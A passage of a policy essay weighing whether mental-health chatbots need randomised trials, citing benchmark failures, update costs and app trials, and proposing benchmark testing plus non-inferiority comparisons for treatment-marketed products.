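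The main argument for requiring a trial is that benchmarks have been wrong about benefits. In the Oxford trial, neither the models' own scores nor the results with simulated patients predicted that users would be worse at identifying conditions than people using other sources. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* likewise warns against mistaking skilled conversation for clinical benefit. Users can't easily tell whether a chatbot has helped them, because many people with depression or anxiety improve over time anyway and may credit the chatbot.

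The practical objection to requiring trials is that each one applies only to the version tested. If every update needed a new trial, developers might keep using an older, less safe model to avoid the delay. Exempting small updates would not fully solve this, because K-Bench found that changing only the instructions can greatly alter how a weak model handles risk.

Requiring trials could also delay useful apps. Mindsurf reduced depression for six months among women with low or middle incomes, most of whom were not seeing a therapist. Without a specialised app, many people would use a general-purpose chatbot instead. Its developer does not have to present it as a health product, and it may have had less testing for health use.

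These objections are strong reasons not to require a trial for every chatbot that might discuss health, but they are much weaker for a product sold as a treatment. Only a comparison between groups can support a company's claim that its app relieves depression, and the trials of Therabot and Kai show that such comparisons are feasible. They should include a workbook or a general-purpose chatbot, not only a waiting list.

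For later versions, a reasonable rule would require benchmark tests on crises and common medical errors before release, then a randomised comparison with the previous version among consenting users. About 390 people per version would usually be enough to show that the new one was not worse by more than 0.2 standard deviations. General-purpose chatbots could undergo the same benchmark tests, but need a trial of effectiveness only if their developers advertised them as treatments.
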